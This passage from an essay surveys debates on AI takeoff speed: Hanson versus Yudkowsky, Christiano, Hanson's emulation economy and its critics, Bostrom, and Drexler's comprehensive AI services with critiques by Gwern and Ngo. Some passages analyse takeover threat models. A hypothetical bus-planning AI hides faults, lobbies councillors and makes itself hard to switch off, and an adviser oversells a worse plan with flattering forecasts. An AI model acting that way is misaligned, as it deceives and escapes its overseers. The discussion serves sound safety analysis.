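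They also disagreed about how much a few insights could do. Yudkowsky's example was calculus, which made a huge range of problems easier. He thought people with a similar insight into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over everyone else. Hanson thought that a few insights are large but most are small. He imagined a system finding twenty deep insights, each doubling its effectiveness, which was just enough to let it find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective. He considered even this nowhere near enough to take over the world, which would require many more such insights or much stronger ones. In the AI research he had looked at, he saw endless variations on a few recycled designs. Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist is a separate question from how soon a small group could find them.

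Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Douglas Lenat's career. In the 1980s Lenat built EURISKO, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI. It eventually stopped making progress, and Lenat concluded that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He began Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge entered mostly by hand, which had reached millions of items after 23 years. Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO had lacked insight and that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. He expected AIs that could use Cyc well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, but language models have since contradicted this.

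Hanson put more weight on the falling price of hardware. He thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. Copying a brain requires fast computers, detailed scans and good models of each type of neuron, but not a theory of how the mind works.

Yudkowsky agreed that hardware left enormous room for improvement, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, but he had stopped trusting forecasts based on hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used trends in computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2008. Supercomputers had grown even faster than Moravec expected, but the AI had not appeared. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing an AI needs depends on its algorithms, and that more minds cannot substitute for better minds. Four chimpanzees together do not match one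 person, and ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a century.

If computing power matters most, several rich companies or states can keep up with one another, because anyone with enough money can buy computers. A secret algorithm is harder to buy, so an advantage in algorithms could leave fewer competing powers.

### Which abstractions to trust

A disagreement about method underlay the debate. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few other analysts had adopted. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Economists had spent decades doing this with their concepts of growth and innovation. Hanson would still allow untested ideas, but he wanted people's confidence in an idea to reflect how much testing it had survived.

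Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to the search process matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with them. Hanson thought perhaps two of five dramatic events in the early fossil record fitted. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming, so writing can hardly have caused the jump in growth. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and that it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions from it. He claimed only loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that progress should speed up when researchers think a million times faster. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that such a change would cause the next speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones. The question was fair, and a theory this loose is also very hard to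 score as a forecast.

Yudkowsky had a better answer to the general demand for tested concepts. Past data usually fit several abstractions, which may give different predictions in new conditions. Moore's Law could describe how computing power grows with time, how it grows with investment in factories and research, or what researchers thinking at human speed can achieve. All three fit the record, but their predictions differ once the researchers themselves run on the latest chips. Only the third implies that each new generation of chips would then arrive sooner because the last one was faster.

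Yudkowsky took another example from economics. Early in the debate he had written that economists seemed to treat discovery as a black box. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on the subject, and he withdrew the remark and read some of it. One model assumed that new ideas come from combining old ones, say three at a time. A hundred ideas would then give 161,700 possible combinations, far more than anyone could explore. But the rest of the model depended only on the conclusion that ideas outnumber the people available to explore them. Data that fit the model therefore support that conclusion but provide very little evidence about where ideas come from.

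Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers applied familiar mathematics to a situation nobody had observed. He asked why that model should count as tested when his own simple model of researchers running on computers did not. Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve fit the same history but imply different futures, which supports Yudkowsky's general point. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the past pattern would not continue. But doubts about economic extrapolation do not make it more likely that a single AI could take over within weeks. That claim needed its own evidence, and the comparison with chimpanzees provided little.

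### How the choice of unit decides the plot

Economists who model growth try to explain total output, and they treat workers and firms as largely interchangeable, so no single one matters much to the result. Yudkowsky started from the inner workings of one mind, so his account centered on an individual from the start. He complained that Hanson's economy was full of "little black boxes" that resembled humans but cost less. Hanson remarked that a future that depends on a series of deep insights is flattering to would-be Einsteins.

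The choice of model also limits the possible outcomes. A model that contains only world output cannot produce a takeover by one project, whatever its inputs. A model of a single self-improving mind leaves out the suppliers, customers and rivals that might hold it back or catch up.

The two scenarios call for different precautions. Hanson expected a transition lasting several years. He suggested requiring developers to show they could pay for any harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance, and letting those worried about losing the race exchange shares. As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky feared that an AI would go from unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, so people would never have a chance to see the danger while they could still act, and the only remedy would be to get the design right beforehand. Yudkowsky added that a week is short only by human standards, since a fast processor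 can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time.

They did discuss one disaster that would not need a single dominant AI. Yudkowsky argued that AIs as a group could leave humans behind even if none ran ahead of the others. They might trade improvements that a biological brain could not use, and then easily agree to exclude people. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with one another, and would not want to endanger those institutions by attacking humans. His reply assumes that AIs could not rewrite the rules to exclude people while keeping their own protections. Yudkowsky thought they could, while Hanson thought it would be far from easy.

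### Christiano's gradualism

Paul Christiano defended the gradualist side in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) without relying on growth modes or brain emulations. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the economy. Similarly, AIs that are mediocre at improving AI should arrive before AIs that are very good at it.

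He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so their weakness at both is little evidence of how suddenly those abilities must appear. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so they should not miss large, easy gains for long.

Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff, with output doubling in four years, would be faster than any growth in history. AI would also transform the world earlier than in a fast takeoff, while it is still fairly weak. Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's point that AI would speed up AI research, but he expected the effect to show in the whole economy well before any one system could take it over.

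## The emulation economy as social science, 1994 to 2016

By the time of the 2008 debate, Hanson had been writing about the economics of copied minds for fourteen years. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if people learned to copy a human mind into a computer before they learned to write an intelligent program from scratch. He turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), later retitled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He then described the resulting society in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which covers details as specific as cooling pipes and swearing.

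A good enough emulation, or "em", would talk, learn and work much like the original person. Hanson compares making one to running an old program on a new computer by imitating the old machine instead of rewriting the program.

Ems require cheap computers, detailed brain scans and models of each type of brain cell. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that none of these was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within about a century. If computers are the last to be ready, people can see ems coming and many can take part from the start, whereas if the cell models are last, ems could arrive by surprise and enrich only a few early movers.

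### How copying drives wages down

The 1994 essay gives the example of a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her training but none of her possessions, so it would need a wage that covered its upkeep. If wages are well above that level, the copy could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The lawyer might reasonably agree, and her copies might accept similar offers. The supply of labour then becomes elastic, so a small rise in pay brings in as many extra workers as employers want.

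Some invented numbers show where the wage settles. Suppose that human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and that running an em costs $5 an hour in hardware, power and cooling. The em works 12 hours a day but has to pay for all 24, so it needs $10 for each hour it works. Loan repayments add $2, so any wage above $12 leaves a surplus.

Suppose that two lawyers, Anna and Ben, become ems. Anna won't agree to more copies unless each can earn $30 an hour, because she wants them to have some luxuries. Ben thinks life at $12 is worth living. Both make copies while the wage is $100, and the wage falls as the copies compete for clients. Anna stops at $30, but Ben continues until the wage reaches $12, by which time his copies do most of the legal work. A human lawyer who needs $40 for food and rent has to find another income. If running costs then halve, the wage can fall to $7.

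Ben's copies might agree to hold out for higher wages, so the result depends on competition from other families of copies like his, though a few are enough. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once developers have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. The $12 wage in the example is 2.4 times the hourly running cost.

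Copying also changes what the population values. After many rounds, most ems descend from the people most willing to accept a hard or short life, and lenders speed this up by financing those people first. Ems that can't bear the thought of a copy ending will turn down profitable short jobs, so they become rarer. Hanson did not expect ems to end up as poor as possible, because an em that spends sensibly on skills and rest can afford more copies in the long run.

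Growth speeds up because factories can make workers as well as machines, so the economy no longer has to wait for people to grow up. In Hanson's 1998 model, output depends on labour, computers and other capital such as buildings and education. Their weights in production are α, γ and β. Let *a* be the yearly improvement in general technology, *h* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computers get cheaper. While only humans can do human work, steady growth is

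(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Once machines can do that work too, labour behaves like computers, and growth becomes

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that population grows by 1.5% and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, a doubling in 16 years. The second gives 45%, a doubling in 18 months, while wages fall as fast as computer prices.

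Human workers do much better in one variation. If customers still want some services from real people, and those services keep a fifth of labour's former weight, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. Both of these versions assume that computer prices keep halving. In another, technology improves and computers get cheaper as producers gain experience, and growth speeds up more sharply. Cutting the weight of human labour by less than 4% then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. To show that such growth was not absurd, Hanson cited his growth-mode model, which then gave a median date of about 2025 for a switch to doubling every year or two, though that date has passed without such a switch.

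Humans in the main scenario can't live on wages, so they need to own assets. As a group they start out owning everything, and their investments grow with the economy. People with no assets, charity or government support are likely to starve. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to spread their wealth across different assets and suggested they sell shares in their future wages. He preferred taxing ems to banning them, because computers would keep improving during a ban, so the eventual transition would be more sudden and would favour the first few ems even more.

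### The book's figures

| | Figure in *The Age of Em* | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the economy | About a month | Output grows about 4,000-fold in a year |
| Typical em speed | 1,000 times human speed | A calendar month feels like 83 years |
| Range of speeds | A million times slower to a million times faster than humans | The fastest ems cost a trillion times as much to run as the slowest |
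| Length of the era | One or two calendar years | 1,000 to 2,000 years of experience at the typical speed |

The book's *Introduction* describes the era as lasting several millennia for typical ems, which is somewhat longer than its own figures allow. The monthly doubling is a working assumption that Hanson chose from a range of months down to days. He based it partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in machinery, roughly one to three months. A 3D printer, for instance, could make about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also based the assumption on how much growth sped up from one past era to the next.

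Because a typical em runs much faster than a human, an economy that doubles every month grows by less than 1% in each year the em experiences, which is slower than the world economy grows now. Ems could therefore work for a century of their own time without much retraining, even though humans would see explosive growth.

### A description in which nothing has to happen

Most of *The Age of Em* is in the present tense. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and applies standard results from physics and engineering, then economics, and finally sociology and psychology.

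The chapters on cities start from the speed of light. For two people to talk naturally in virtual reality, a signal has to travel from one to the other and back in less time than they take to react. An em running at a thousand times human speed reacts in about a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres, so such ems have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. They crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where pipes for cooling and transport fill about half the space.

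Most em workers at any moment are "spurs", copies that do a job lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn is lost. An em deciding whether to make a spur considers whether it wants to remember the work, and does not think of the spur's end as a death.

All the copies of one human form a "clan", which takes over much of a family's role. Clans lend money to members, advise them based on other copies' experience and are legally responsible for what they do. About a thousand clans earn most of the wages, and children are rare. Police can send a spur, a short-lived copy, to search private records. It reports only the crimes it finds and then ends, so anything else it saw is lost.

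The four questions used earlier to compare scenarios have unusual answers here. The grammatical subjects are ems, clans and cities in general. Hanson orders the book by academic discipline, so he can invite readers to skip around. The book has no ending beyond his remark that something stranger may follow. It gives a rough century for the arrival of ems but no dates for particular events, and it covers the transition from our world briefly, near the end.

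This form lets a reader check each claim against the research Hanson cites without first accepting a chain of events. But it also obscures whether the economy would have time to settle. The economy doubles only 12 to 24 times during the era. Ems think fast enough to rewrite a contract or a law in that time, but a building that takes a month to put up takes 83 years as they experience it.

Hanson said he aimed to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be". He wanted a simple baseline that others could vary, so where he could not pick the most likely value, he picked a convenient one. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation, and the wage result depends heavily on this assumption. He accepted that strong global limits on copying could prevent that result, but thought they would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

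According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. Both figures estimate how often the analysis will be useful, not how likely the em era is. He told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserved its own book, and that ems met that standard.

### Caplan's docile workers

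Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, attacked the book in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It. He accepted the technology for the sake of argument. His main objection was that Hanson reasons from how people usually behave, yet expects nearly all ems to be copies of a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan thought employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint, and that most of what Hanson wrote about ems' loves, loyalties and politics would therefore be wrong.

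In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to accept his premises and judge how well his hundreds of forecasts matched standard academic theory. Caplan answered that at least 90% of the details were wrong, and ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile of tenured social scientists for accuracy. Hanson replied that docility hardly affected low wages, fast growth, city size, the use of spurs or the advantage of training one em and copying it many times. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

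Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and published his comments as *Hanson's Predictions* in Bet On It. Hanson rescored them in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* in Overcoming Bias. He set aside four of the 23 passages, saying that Caplan had misread two, quibbled over a word in another and declined to judge the fourth.

| Page | Main subject | Passages | Caplan agreed | Caplan disagreed | Hanson set aside |
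|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Growth and innovation | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 216 | City size | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 241 | Clans and work teams | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 304 | Identity | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 336 | Ordinary humans | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 23 | 7 | 12 | 4 |

Caplan concluded that the book was "only 80% wrong", though he admitted he didn't know how to score the exercise. Hanson counted 12 wrong out of 19 passages, or 63%, and added that Caplan would have found only 31% wrong without the premise of robot-like ems. That figure assumes Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six passages he rejected on that ground. Excluding those six leaves six wrong out of 13, or 46%. Excluding instead the three of Caplan's seven agreements that read "Very vague, but ok" leaves 12 wrong out of 16, or 75%.

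All six rejections that Hanson traced to robot-like ems are on pages 241 and 304, which deal with clans and identity. Caplan mostly had other complaints about the pages on growth and cities. He pointed out, for example, that telecommuting had done little to change cities so far. Hanson answered that virtual meetings would be a nearly perfect substitute for real ones at short range, and that signal delays would keep fast ems close together. So Hanson was largely right that his economics holds even if ems are docile, but Caplan was right that much of Hanson's sociology doesn't. However, the test covered only five pages and measured one economist's agreement with another.

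Caplan also expected ems to be slaves. In Econlib (2016), he predicted that people would treat them much as they treat characters in a video game. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people that way. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under fear of execution. He also noted that free workers quit if an employer hurts them, so research on them can't show how an owner would treat workers who can't leave. Hanson published a summary of his reading on the economics of slavery, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of its statements simply wrong. Hanson's best point was that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be either people who had volunteered to die, presumably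 on the promise of decent treatment, or people killed against their will.

If ems are not docile, humans have more to fear from them. Caplan supposed that each em generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and calculated a risk of about 40% per calendar year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. At the typical em speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, making the risk about 18% in one year and 33% over two. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems, who relied on the same laws and banks as humans, would therefore protect human property.

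Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate, because zoning, scarce resources and hostile governments would get in the way. Hanson answered that farming and industry must have faced obstacles too, and that the first city to remove them might quickly dominate the world. A later review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but cautioned against being very confident of it. It listed regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions. "Explosive" in this literature usually means more than about 30% a year, so the review's conclusion does not imply that monthly doubling is plausible.

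### Ems that stop being human

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex, liked it but had the opposite complaint. He doubted that ems would come before other AI, but he worried more that they wouldn't stay human. Employers could give every em the equivalent of a permanent stimulant with no bodily side effects, or control the part of its mind that feels reward. Researchers could test such changes on thousands of identical copies and reload any that went wrong. Alexander expected the result to resemble the "Ascended Economy", his name for a future, drawn from the writer Nick Land, in which companies run by algorithms sell to one another and nobody outside benefits. He suspected that Hanson kept ems human to make his future relatable, as *Star Wars* does with its human pilots.

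Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* that much apparent waste is useful. Breaks raise productivity, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and workers who focus only on their immediate task lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He added that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, was the sort of person an em economy would copy.

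This is a good answer for the first ems but a weaker one later in the era, because the book assumes that engineers can make only limited adjustments to minds they don't understand, and easy experiments on copies are the most likely way for that to change. Hanson had written in 1994 that if drugs or even torture proved effective at reshaping an em's values, somebody somewhere would probably use them. He hoped that ordinary human variety would make such methods unnecessary.

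Anders Sandberg, who had studied the feasibility of brain emulation, predicted in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the book would become a classic even if economists ignored it, because later science fiction about uploading would have to define itself against it. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) describes the book's central method as applying current social science to a future scenario. Baum found the book by far the most detailed account of an em world and thought it useful to people interested in futures studies generally.

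### Bostrom's version of the low-wage world

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had described a similar economy two years earlier, in a chapter on what happens if no single AI takes control. Bostrom compares workers with horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful until cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, humans own capital, so they could grow rich while their wages collapsed. Copied minds would earn little more than their upkeep. An employer might save a copied worker's state just after a holiday, run a copy for a day, delete that copy and start again from the saved state.

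Hanson and Bostrom agree on most of this mechanism but judge the outcome differently. Hanson judges it by how life seems to the ems. They have comfortable virtual surroundings, work they enjoy and no hunger, and his summary ends, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Bostrom doubts that competition will keep producing minds with lives worth having. He thinks play, friendship and perhaps consciousness would survive only if they helped with the work or used no resources. In the extreme case, he imagines "a Disneyland without children", an economy of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

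Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly because they consider different periods. Hanson assumes that ems remain close to the human range during the year or two he describes, so a reader who accepts that a good copy of a person is a person has little reason to doubt that ems are conscious. Bostrom also asks about the minds that later selection would produce.

Both think stopping such selection would take global coordination. Hanson considers this far beyond present human abilities, and warns that half-hearted limits on copying would favour whoever evades them. Bostrom takes the possibility more seriously. He suggests that a multipolar world might still become a singleton, through a treaty or because one power gains a decisive lead in a second technological leap.

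## Advanced AI as a set of services: Drexler's proposal of 2019

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, driving, designing spacecraft and writing software. The collection would eventually cover almost any task, including developing new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. Hanson's ems and Bostrom's superintelligences are minds with aims of their own, but Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to resemble a mind at all.

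Drexler first became known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo noticed a parallel between that work and the AI proposal, since Drexler had also preferred precise manufacturing to tiny machines that copy themselves. The report grew out of documents that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018. It has forty sections and no narrative, and Scott Alexander complained in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* that its claims blur together after a while.

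### Research as a collection of tasks

Developing an AI system involves choosing a design, preparing data, writing a training method, running tests and finding out what users want. None of these jobs requires being good at everything. Drexler argued that AI will gradually automate AI research, because AI will allow people to automate human tasks bit by bit, and the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.

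By 2017, researchers were already using AI to search for better network designs and training rules. People still had to decide what the search should cover, and Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary for some time. But faster testing makes each human idea more productive, and some of the results are better research tools.

Drexler's proposal keeps Yudkowsky's feedback loop but spreads it across many services. One service might improve chips, another training methods and a third the tests, and each would benefit from the others' products. Progress could speed up without any obvious limit even if no program rewrote itself. Drexler therefore accepted that an "intelligence explosion" was possible, but saw no reason for it to happen inside one agent.

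Like Christiano, Drexler expected weak versions of an ability to come before strong ones. Developers would use the early versions to speed up ordinary research, so broad services should exist before a self-improving agent. Packing all the research into one program would make the work harder to inspect without reducing it.

### Services, agents and bounded tasks

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. For example, a navigation program serves a driver, and a traffic-prediction program serves the navigation program.

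An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Drexler argued that there is no need for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can do almost anything, modifies itself and pursues wide-ranging goals in the world. He did not object to agents in general. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent that provides a service.

A bounded task has limits on its scope, duration and resources. LessWrong's definition of an AI service includes similar limits. A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalled a conversation from around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that a machine trying to play the best possible chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Finding the best move possible in three minutes on a particular computer is a bounded task, because acquiring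 more computers next year would not help.

A bounded task can still require enormous knowledge. A translator does better with some grasp of history, chemistry and psychology, but a translation program has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Drexler argued that stronger optimisation can make such a system safer. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. If developers penalise an AI system for the computing it uses, training should likewise remove any planning that doesn't help with the task. This works only if developers apply the penalty, and those with computing to spare may care only about results.

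Drexler also separated learning from competence. People learn while they work, but developers can train a system in one place and release a fixed version of it. A fleet of N vehicles that pools its records gains experience N times as fast as one vehicle. If developers promptly correct each new error, any particular vehicle has about a 1/N chance of being the one to encounter it, or 0.1% in a fleet of a thousand.

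### A transport system built two ways

Drexler sketched how services could divide up engineering design. The same approach can be applied to a city's bus network, here with invented limits.

| Service | Task | Budget | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Turn residents' wishes into written requirements | Two weeks | City council |
| Design | Propose ten networks that meet them | 5,000 processor-hours | Competing design service |
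| Forecasting | Estimate costs, journey times and likely objections | 1,000 processor-hours | Engineers, using records of past projects |
| Criticism | Find ways each network could fail | Three days | Engineers |
| Driving | Take one bus along one route | One trip | Monitoring service and safety regulator |
| Timetabling | Set tomorrow's departures | One hour a night | Bus operator |
| Upgrading | Train new driving software on the fleet's records | One release a month | Independent test team |

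The council chooses among the surviving designs. If the forecasts are poor, the council can replace the forecasting service and keep the rest. The timetabling service gains nothing from influencing an election three years away, because its task ends tonight.

Alternatively, the council could tell one system to keep average journey times as low as possible, and give it control of the buses, traffic lights and budget. That system would still have to consult, design, forecast and drive, but as part of one long plan. If it predicted that the council would cut its budget in the third year, then hiding a fault, campaigning for friendlier councillors or making itself hard to switch off could help keep journeys short. Nobody would have to program these aims, because they follow from a goal with no end date.

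How the council scores advice also matters. Suppose the best network would save each passenger ten minutes a day but, if described honestly, has only a 50% chance of approval. A worse network would save eight minutes and, with flattering forecasts, has a 90% chance. If rejection saves nothing, the expected savings are 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 minutes, so an adviser rewarded for actual results does better by overselling the worse network. Drexler suggested rewarding advisers for the value a proposal would have if the client accepted it, which here means comparing ten minutes with eight. He warned that competition could bring the problem back, because clients may prefer the adviser who tells them what they want to hear.

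Dividing the work does not remove long-term ambition either. The council still has plans for the next decade, and a company or an army could use the same services to gain power. Drexler thought his approach made it easier to answer what AI systems might choose to do, and drew attention to what people might do with them.

### General ability without a date of arrival

In the bus example, the services can together plan, negotiate, drive and write software, but no single service can do all four. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), slides from a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in CAIS as "general" does in AGI.

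Drexler compares services to tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps are tasks that no service can do yet. When a request falls into a gap, a service that develops other services tries to fill it, which takes longer and costs more the first time. Services could go from covering 70% to 90% of the tasks people pay for without any one product marking the arrival of general AI.

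Drexler expected surprises to start small and grow, so developers would have experience with small ones before they met large ones. Small aircraft, for example, crashed before large ones did. He noted that weak nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions, which complicates Yudkowsky's reactor example. The 57th layer did take the reactor past a threshold, but engineers then had more than two years to study chain reactions before anyone exploded a bomb.

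Advanced AI could still arrive quickly without a decisive moment. Drexler estimated that computers were already powerful enough for it. In 2017 a machine costing about $150,000 could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and recognising ten images a second took about a hundred-thousandth of that capacity. He supposed that comparable work takes about a thousandth of the brain's activity, which would give the machine 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵, or 100 times, the brain's capacity. Similar estimates gave ratios of 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. The brain fractions are guesses, but the machine would still match the brain if the one for images were a hundred times too high. If Drexler is right, software is the only remaining obstacle, and services could spread as fast as developers can write it.

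A future of AI services doesn't have to be multipolar either, because one lab could lead even if no single AI agent does. Drexler thought AI research could remain spread among many groups, but that rapid progress with privately owned tools might also leave one group far ahead.

By the four questions used earlier to compare scenarios, the report is even less like a story than *The Age of Em*. Its sentences are mostly about tasks, services and developers. Drexler doesn't assume which research tasks AI will take over first or how quickly. The report has no ending, because complete coverage of tasks is a limit that the collection of services approaches. He gives no probabilities or dates.

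### The pressure to turn tools into agents

One line of criticism began as a response to an earlier proposal. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" that works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools would lose to agents.

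The economic reason is that people slow things down. If human review takes up half the time for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. If review takes a tenth, the limit is tenfold. People can also make the results worse. In chess matches between teams that each paired a human with a computer, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mainly chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

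The other reason is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to study, how long to think or which experiment to run next. Gwern added that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

The argument about learning barely weakens Drexler's proposal, because his services can act. A program that selects training data for a translation system makes choices, but only about data and within a budget. Gwern's examples show that limited agency is useful, but not that a research system also needs goals beyond its research.

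The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler conceded that machines would take over fast decisions in areas such as missile defence and trading, but thought people could keep control of strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose. They can also approve fast responses in advance, as governments do in nuclear planning. These arguments deal with speed, but the chess players lost their role because their judgement was worse than the machines'. Drexler's answer is that leaders can't be sure an AI's choices will match their own preferences, so they will want to keep the final say. That is convincing for a council whose voters disagree about what a good bus network is, but less so for a trading firm, where, as in chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Drexler thought that agents built simply to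 make money would present particularly difficult problems.

A shorter post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another route. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A reviewer could reject that step, but would have a good reason to approve it if the plan is the best one available.

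Drexler thought there was surprisingly little practical incentive to build AGI agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this. But an agent that books a trip and stops is still a service in Drexler's sense, so this demand counts against his claim only to the extent that customers want agents with open-ended goals.

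### Work that is hard to divide

Ngo, who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, agreed with part of it. He thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. A system could learn to imitate lawyers from court documents, for example, without understanding law as lawyers do.

His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used his own essay as an example. To write it, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations, reading and general knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold it and pass it to another that did the writing.

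Ngo allowed that a powerful AI might have parts, but doubted that the parts would have functions people could specify or understand. Systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems assembled from hand-designed pieces. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the lobes together could be as dangerous as any other agent. Many services would also need the same general skills, so it might be more efficient to merge them.

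Drexler's report contains a partial answer. Companies combine chemists, accountants and engineers because most of what each knows is of little use to the others, and he expected AI to benefit from specialisation in the same way. He cited a translation system that learned to send each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. This example supports his claim that dividing labour is efficient. But it also supports Ngo, because the experts' specialities emerged in training and were peculiar mixtures of grammar and meaning, not jobs that a manager could describe.

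Ngo also questioned the proposal as a guide to research. He thought unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services and were more likely to cause a catastrophe. With illustrative figures, cutting a 50% risk from agents by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk from services by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. The comparison reverses if the risk from services is 10%. He still found CAIS more valuable as a research agenda than as a prediction.

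### Services that combine into an agent

A system made of safe parts can still be dangerous. Navigation software is a mild example. Each driver asks only for a quick route, and no part of the system is meant to cause congestion or goes beyond its task. But Gwern points out that when thousands of drivers follow such advice, traffic across an area can get much worse.

Ngo was more worried about whatever coordinates the services. Combining them for an unfamiliar job takes a broad understanding of the world, and carrying out a complex plan may take a long time. An overseer that does both is general and long-running, and it can use every other service. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagreed about whether the divided version could compete.

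He also described how a company's AI services might gradually merge into one system, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. This could happen once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution, because the company then has no reason to keep paying the executive. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The scenario resembles Critch's story of competing automated firms.

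Drexler accepted that services could combine into something with unintended, agent-like behaviour, just as evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. But he did not think that every system that develops in some direction is an agent. The world economy, for example, gathers resources and improves technology through millions of separate tasks, without an overall plan.

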